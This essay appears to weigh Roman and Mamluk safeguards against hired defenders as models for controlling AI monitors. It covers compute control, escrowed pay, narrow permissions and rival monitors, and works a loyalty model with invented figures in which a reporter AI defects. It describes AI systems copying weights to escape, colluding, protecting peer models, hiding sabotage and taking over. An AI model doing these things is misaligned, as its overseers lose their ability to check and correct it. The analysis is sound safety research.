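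Two relevant cases appear elsewhere in the catalogue. In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him defeat rebels who had taken Beijing, and the Manchus put their own emperor on the throne. This is one of the closest parallels to calling in a powerful AI during an emergency. The catalogue describes the Normans as conquerors with better cavalry and castles, without mentioning that those in Italy had first come as hired soldiers. The catalogue is about superintelligence, so its conclusions apply less well to a monitor of roughly human ability.

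*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous essay with a serious argument, examines the Mamluks in more depth. Muslim rulers bought Mamluks as enslaved boys, usually from the Turkic steppe, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers for ten to fifteen years, then freed them and granted them land. To stop Mamluks from founding dynasties, the state barred their sons from becoming Mamluks and took back their land when they died.

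In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them together on an island in the Nile. He died while they were fighting off a French crusade. His widow and a eunuch official hid his death and ran the state with the Mamluk commanders. The sultan's son Turanshah arrived and threatened to purge the senior Mamluks, who killed him in May 1250. Mamluks ruled for the next 267 years, and by the late thirteenth century they alone recruited and trained new Mamluks.

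According to *al-Mamluk Takeover*, this shows that an agent that is aligned at first may not stay aligned, and that an agent can overthrow its employer without being superintelligent. The second inference is sound, since the Mamluks only had to be better at their work than anyone else and act together in a crisis. The first is doubtful, because nothing shows that the Mamluks were ever loyal to the dynasty. They may have been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought and promoted them, and felt they owed nothing to a son who threatened them. In that case their training worked, but it made them loyal to one man, and that loyalty did not pass to his son when he died. An AI trained to obey particular people could pose the same problem.

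Mamluks resemble AI systems more than the federates do in one respect, because they too were largely the product of their employer's training. They resemble paid defenders less, because a slave has not agreed to a bargain. The essay makes fun of readers who conclude that using AI agents is like owning slave-soldiers. It also suggests that the takeover turned out well, and quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who praised the Mamluks for saving Islam. But Ibn Khaldun held office under Mamluk sultans, and the dynasty the Mamluks replaced would have judged the takeover differently.

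The two rules worked roughly as intended for a long time, although some Mamluks promoted their sons. They kept individual families from accumulating power, but the danger came from the corps as a whole, which needed no heirs because it could buy and train new members. Once the corps controlled that process, no outside ruler could change what the next generation learned. A developer would be in a similar position if its AI systems trained their own successors and people could no longer check the result.

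## Which Roman safeguards could work for AI

While people still control the training of new AI systems, they can choose what kind of defender to hire, which Rome seldom could. They can also adapt most of the safeguards Rome used on its federates. A safeguard transfers if a developer could make it work with the tools of 2026. It transfers in part if it would work only for some jobs or some kinds of AI, and it fails if it needs something that an AI's employer lacks.

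### Dispersal and the similarity of models

Rome scattered settlers so that they could not change sides together. A developer could likewise use defenders from different companies or training runs, so that one flaw would not affect them all. The models would need to differ in both blind spots and goals, because a monitor that shared a saboteur's blind spots would miss the sabotage, and one that shared its goals would notice the sabotage but not report it.

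The evidence on blind spots is discouraging, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a larger group of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

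Buying a monitor from another developer helped very little. Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. An employer that needs a very capable monitor will therefore tend to get one whose mistakes resemble those of the system it watches.

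*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If two monitors each missed 30% of sabotage and their failures were independent, both would miss the same act 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, both would miss it about 25% of the time, so the second monitor would add little. The 25% is only an illustration, because missing sabotage is different from making a bad forecast and newer models have replaced most of those in these studies.

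Less is known about models' goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models have more similar preferences, even across model families, and suggests overlapping training data as the cause. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was risk-averse, though the degree varied by developer.

But these preferences may not be fixed goals. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models made choices while doing different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. So two models that agree in a questionnaire might disagree while doing their tasks.

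Similar preferences are dangerous only if both AIs would welcome the same takeover. Two AIs that each want power for themselves have similar preferences but are still rivals. The Roman safeguard of dispersal would therefore partly work for AI. Using AIs from several developers gives some protection against a flaw that only one developer's AIs have, but an employer should not treat the defenders' reports as independent evidence.

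### Successors with different goals

A developer also has to prevent a defender from wanting its successor to win. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes varying the goals that each generation forms early in training, while still trying to make its final goals match those of humans. But the memo acknowledges that an AI's job may determine its goals no matter how developers train it. A personal assistant, for instance, may always end up wanting to help its user.

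Developers can also pass on a model's traits by accident. In subliminal learning, first described in 2025, a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's output and picks up traits that the output never mentions. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats may develop the same preference. A defender that helps produce training data could therefore pass on its goals unintentionally.

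The risk depends on how closely the two models are related. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that they must start training from the same random values. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in experiments with small models and a taste for particular animals:

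| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting values, different order of data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting values and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

A fresh start therefore helps much more than reordering the data, which is one of the memo's suggestions. But it does not protect completely, since the largest gain in the bottom row was 61 points. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so a developer who checks a successor only for its predecessor's known faults could miss a new one.

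A tiny model's preference for bears or elephants is weak evidence about a large model's goals. Still, a developer has good reason to start a successor from new random values and keep the defender's output out of its training. That could be expensive, because developers increasingly use existing models to train new ones. This form of dispersal partly carries over to AI, but nobody can yet confirm that a model and its successor have different goals.

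### Control of computing power

AI systems need computers as armies need grain, and people still control most of the supply. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A company can slow down or switch off its AI defender far more easily than Constantius could starve the Goths. But his blockade worked because the Goths could not get affordable grain elsewhere, and a company would likewise need to prevent its defender from getting computing power elsewhere.

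That is much easier for training than for running a model. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, but that a cluster of a few can then run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If somebody copies a model, its developer may never be able to prove that no copies remain.

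To escape this control, a defender would need its weights, suitable computers and a way to pay for those computers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) judges that AI agents cannot yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that language models replicated themselves in experiments, but notes that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialised equipment and much more hardware.

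People could supply the hardware an AI defender lacks. Barnett warns of smuggled chips and of states that might stockpile hardware before an international ban. A state or rival company that offered a defender somewhere to run would give it a better alternative to staying with its current employer, as Capua did for Rainulf. Better algorithms also reduce the hardware needed, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. A training run that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 370 in three years at the lower rate, or about three GPUs in two years at the higher rate.

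A defender can also gain control of computing power from inside the company. Alaric starved Rome by seizing the Tiber, and an AI that manages a data centre would have similar control over the company's computing power. Even without that power, a defender is hard to switch off if the company cannot work without it. Control of computing power therefore works as a safeguard for AI as long as people can do without the defender and its weights stay on the company's machines, because the company cannot shut down a copy running on somebody else's computers.

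### Escrow instead of hostages

The closest benign counterpart to a hostage is pay held in escrow, which gives the defender something to lose if it defects. Finnveden advises against trying to deter, punish or threaten AIs into good behaviour, which would rule out threats to harm an AI or its copies. He considers threats the opposite of a deal that benefits both sides and fears where they would lead. His rule still lets developers do things an AI dislikes, such as training it in a new skill, as long as the AI's dislike is not the reason. By that rule, a company could switch off a monitor to stop it from doing harm, but could not delete its copies to frighten other monitors.

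Practical reasons support the same rule. Losing its escrow leaves an AI no worse off than if it had never made the deal, but fear of torture or the destruction of everything it values gives it a reason to strike first. Later models would also learn from such threats that humans are dangerous to work for.

In 408 Rome failed to protect its hostages from its own soldiers. A company would similarly have to protect escrowed pay from its own managers and creditors, which is why independent trustees matter. With that protection, this safeguard would work better for AI than it did for Rome, at least with a patient AI that expects people to eventually discover what it did.

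### Narrow permissions

Rome could not disarm its federates without making them useless. But an AI that only reports on other systems doesn't need weapons, and it may need little access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

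Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined or altered the models' internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools. An investigator that can only ask questions may therefore be nearly as useful as one with much more power over the system it investigates, and it can do less damage if it turns against the people who employ it.

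The limits have to work in practice. The OpenAI agents that posted on a German wiki in June 2026 were supposed to have read-only internet access. Roman emperors also gave successful commanders more and more authority, and a company must resist doing the same with a successful reporter.

Narrow permissions work well for AI systems that only report. They work only partly for monitoring, because a monitor with no power to change anything can still do harm by failing to report what it sees. They mostly fail for active defence, which requires the power that the employer would like to withhold. A company should therefore prefer reports whenever people have time to act on them, and leave the power to act with people or with simple tools that people understand.

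### Rival defenders

A company could pay two AIs to report on each other, but this works only while they remain rivals. Zeno relied on the rivalry between the two Theoderics until they stopped fighting each other and each sent him demands. AIs may protect each other even without a common cause. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models acted to protect another model without being promised a reward.

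Honest rivals can also mislead their employer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the same company. If two rival monitors both approve a piece of work, they may be colluding or may have missed the same fault.

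An accusation is more useful than an approval because people can check it. If one monitor identifies sabotaged code and engineers confirm it, the company does not need to know whether the monitor is loyal. Redwood Research also points out that a company may need to pay only one AI, or a few, whereas the defenders of a besieged city might have to pay every resident who could open a gate. Using rival defenders would therefore work in part for AI, because it gives a company more chances to hear of a plot, although it cannot assure the company that no plot exists.

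### Rank and a lasting stake

Rome gave some commanders a career and a place in society that they would lose by rebelling. An AI could have a similar stake through property and enforceable contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, or through a claim on the company's future profits. The AI would have to keep valuing that stake more than anything it could gain outside human control. This is uncertain if what an AI wants depends on what it is doing. The models that Trhlik and colleagues tested changed their choices most on subjects such as self-preservation and who should come to harm, which also matter most for loyalty.

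The greater danger is that the stake itself adds to the defender's power, as Alaric's command in Illyricum did by giving him access to arsenals as well as an income. Payments differ in how freely an AI can spend them and how much lasting influence they bring. A donation to animal welfare gives the AI little of either, while company shares with voting rights could give it a lot of both, and it could use them to seek more.

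Legal rights also restrain an AI only while it needs the courts. An AI that could protect its own property would be like Euric, who no longer needed the emperor's permission to hold Aquitaine. And Stilicho's execution shows that an employer may destroy a loyal officer anyway. An economic stake managed by trustees would partly work for AI, but authority over staff, budgets or the training of other models would not, because it would give the defender more power before anyone knows whether it is loyal.

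### An independent army

For an AI company, the counterpart of a Roman army would be people and trusted AI systems that can find sabotage, contain it and keep the business running without the paid defender. They also need to be able to check the defender's most important claims, though they need not be as good as the defender at everything.

This capacity makes a defender's loyalty easier to secure. If the company's own people and tools could make up for half the loss in the earlier example, d would fall from 40 points to 20. The price of a defender with linear preferences would then fall from about 47% of a takeover's value to about 24%. A defender with satiable preferences would have to trust the company's promise only a little over a quarter of the time, instead of a little over half.

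The other safeguards also depend on what the company can do by itself:

| Roman safeguard | AI counterpart | What people must be able to do without the defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Models from several developers, and successors with different goals | Test whether the models really differ | Transfers in part |
| Control of food | Control of computing power | Keep the weights secure and work without the defender | Transfers in part, and fails if a copy escapes |
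| Hostages | Pay in escrow | Find out later what the defender did | Transfers |
| Disarmament | Narrow permissions | Enforce the limits and act on reports | Transfers for reporting, fails for active defence |
| Rival leaders | Competing defenders | Check each one's accusations | Transfers in part |
| Rank | A lasting economic stake | Refuse demands for more control | Transfers in part |
| A Roman army | Human experts and trusted AI | Keep its own skills up to date | Transfers, but needs constant investment |

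A company that relies on the defender for any of these tasks has only the defender's word that the safeguard is working. For example, narrow permissions do little to limit a defender that administers them, and escrow doesn't deter misconduct if the defender writes the only record of what it did.

Keeping this capacity strong enough is difficult. Human reviewers are already struggling with the amount of code that AI produces. Older models are easier to trust, but Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to underrate more accurate models, because it cannot recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. An old model monitoring a new one may therefore raise false alarms about the new model's best work and miss its cleverest sabotage. A company would have to train people, keep some important work simple enough for them to understand, and sometimes delay a new model until they catch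 up.

### Safeguards that Rome lacked

Developers can examine a model's internal activity, and under favourable conditions this works. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three odd objectives in each of two models, including promoting an imaginary dessert and arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy. The method found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing its objective, and suppressing them strongly enough stopped the behaviour completely.

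Harder tests give less reassuring results. In *AuditBench*, internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from about 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models. They made little difference on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from sample conversations. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Even with the best prompting tool, the investigator failed in 42% of runs, although it had been told there was something to find and could make ten guesses.

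*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a better result with a newer method that retrains only a limited part of a model. The method worked on all seven *AuditBench* models in its main test, but the researchers had screened thirteen models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly and often. An AI that was scheming carefully would show its behaviour as rarely as possible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results with planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. So although inspection can turn up evidence against a defender, as of 2026 a clean result does not prove that the defender can be trusted.

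Staged cases can catch a defender that accepts an obvious bribe or overlooks planted sabotage. They are less reliable evidence of loyalty, even if the AI never suspects a test. Trhlik and colleagues compared how models ranked countries in different writing tasks, and found significant differences in 37% of 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons. They conclude that a safety result from one setting gives limited assurance about another. A monitor that refuses 1,000 bribes while reviewing code might behave differently when it writes a summary for the board.

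Restoring an earlier version is mechanically the most reliable of the three, since the company only has to load a saved copy. Rome could not turn Alaric back into the officer he had been in 394. The company still has to notice the problem, however, and choose a copy from before it began. Restoring a model doesn't repair damaged research or recall a copy that has escaped, and if the flaw arose early in training, every saved version may have it. The restored model may also lack any information about a deal the company made with the later one, so people would have to keep a record of what they promised.

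### A reporter and its successor

Suppose a company hires an AI to report sabotage in its safety research. The AI can read code and experimental records and message a group of engineers, but it can't change or stop anything. The company makes a small donation for each report the engineers confirm, and trustees hold a larger sum until people can judge all of the AI's work.

Eight months later the company replaces its main research model with a more capable successor, and keeps the reporter to watch it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the successor can handle tasks four times as long as the best model could when the reporter started. The engineers find the successor's work much harder to check.

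The loyalty condition can show how this affects the reporter. Let q be its trust that the company will pay, and v the chance that people will discover any defection. A reporter that defects without being discovered still expects to be paid if humans keep control. Subtracting that possible pay from what it would earn by staying loyal gives the condition for loyalty:

q·C·[v·P + (1 − v)·d] > d·T

These invented figures assume that the reporter's wants are mostly cheap to satisfy, and that it shares the research models' goals:

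| Quantity | Before the successor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the promise (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Value of the pay (C) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of a takeover (T) | 1 | 1 |
| Humans' chance of keeping control if the reporter is loyal (P) | 85% | 60% |
| Fall in that chance if it defects (d) | 5 points | 20 points |
| Chance of discovering a defection (v) | 80% | 20% |
| Left side of the condition | 0.31 | 0.13 |
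| Right side | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Result | Stays loyal | Defects |

The company has kept its word, and the reporter still wants the same things. But the reporter now gains more by keeping quiet, because the successor is more dangerous and people are less able to discover the reporter's silence. More money would not help, since even pay that satisfied the reporter completely would raise the left side only to 0.14.

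Changing any one of four other figures would make loyalty the better choice again:

- The successor's goals differ enough from the reporter's that a takeover is worth less than about 0.63 to it.
- People can discover a defection at least 62% of the time.
- The reporter's trust in the promise rises to at least 80%.
- The company's other defences reduce d to 8 points or less.

The company can influence the successor's goals only before it trains the successor. If it trained the successor from random initial weights and kept the reporter's output out of the training data, the takeover might be worth only 0.1 to the reporter, which would then stay loyal by a wide margin. But the successor could offer the reporter a reward. With T at 0.1, a reward worth about 0.18 to the reporter, after allowing for its doubts, would be enough to make it switch sides.

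Narrow permissions weaken least of the other safeguards. The reporter still cannot damage anything directly, as long as nobody has expanded its permissions to help it keep up with the successor. The escrow also still works if the trustees have the money and the company has kept the records, though it is worth less to the reporter now that humans are less likely to stay in control. The company can still switch the reporter off, but it has less control over the successor if that system has begun to manage the data centre or the company has come to depend on its work.

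The company has to repeat inspection and staged tests for the successor, because a clean result for the reporter or the old research model is very little evidence about the new one. It can restore the old research model if it has kept a copy, but it then gives up the successor's extra ability, which may be hard to accept if a competitor has a similar model. The reporter and the successor could also watch each other, which gives the company two possible sources of accusations, but their agreement would prove little unless engineers could check what they agreed on.

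The company should also decide what to do with the reporter before it becomes obsolete. It could offer a final payment for a full account of any sabotage that the reporter or its copies had concealed, and promise to keep the model afterwards. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests an "easy retirement", in which an AI keeps running slowly in a secure environment. A reporter with no future work to lose may be more willing to disclose what it knows, and engineers can check much of what it reveals against work they already have.

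Some researchers warn that the time for making deals with AIs may be short. If capabilities jump quickly, one model may be too weak for the company to need a deal with it, and the next too strong for the company to afford one. Hiring the stronger model to monitor itself would not solve that problem. If engineers cannot check its reports and the older model reporting on it cannot follow its work, the company should keep it away from safety research and from the training of other models until they can.
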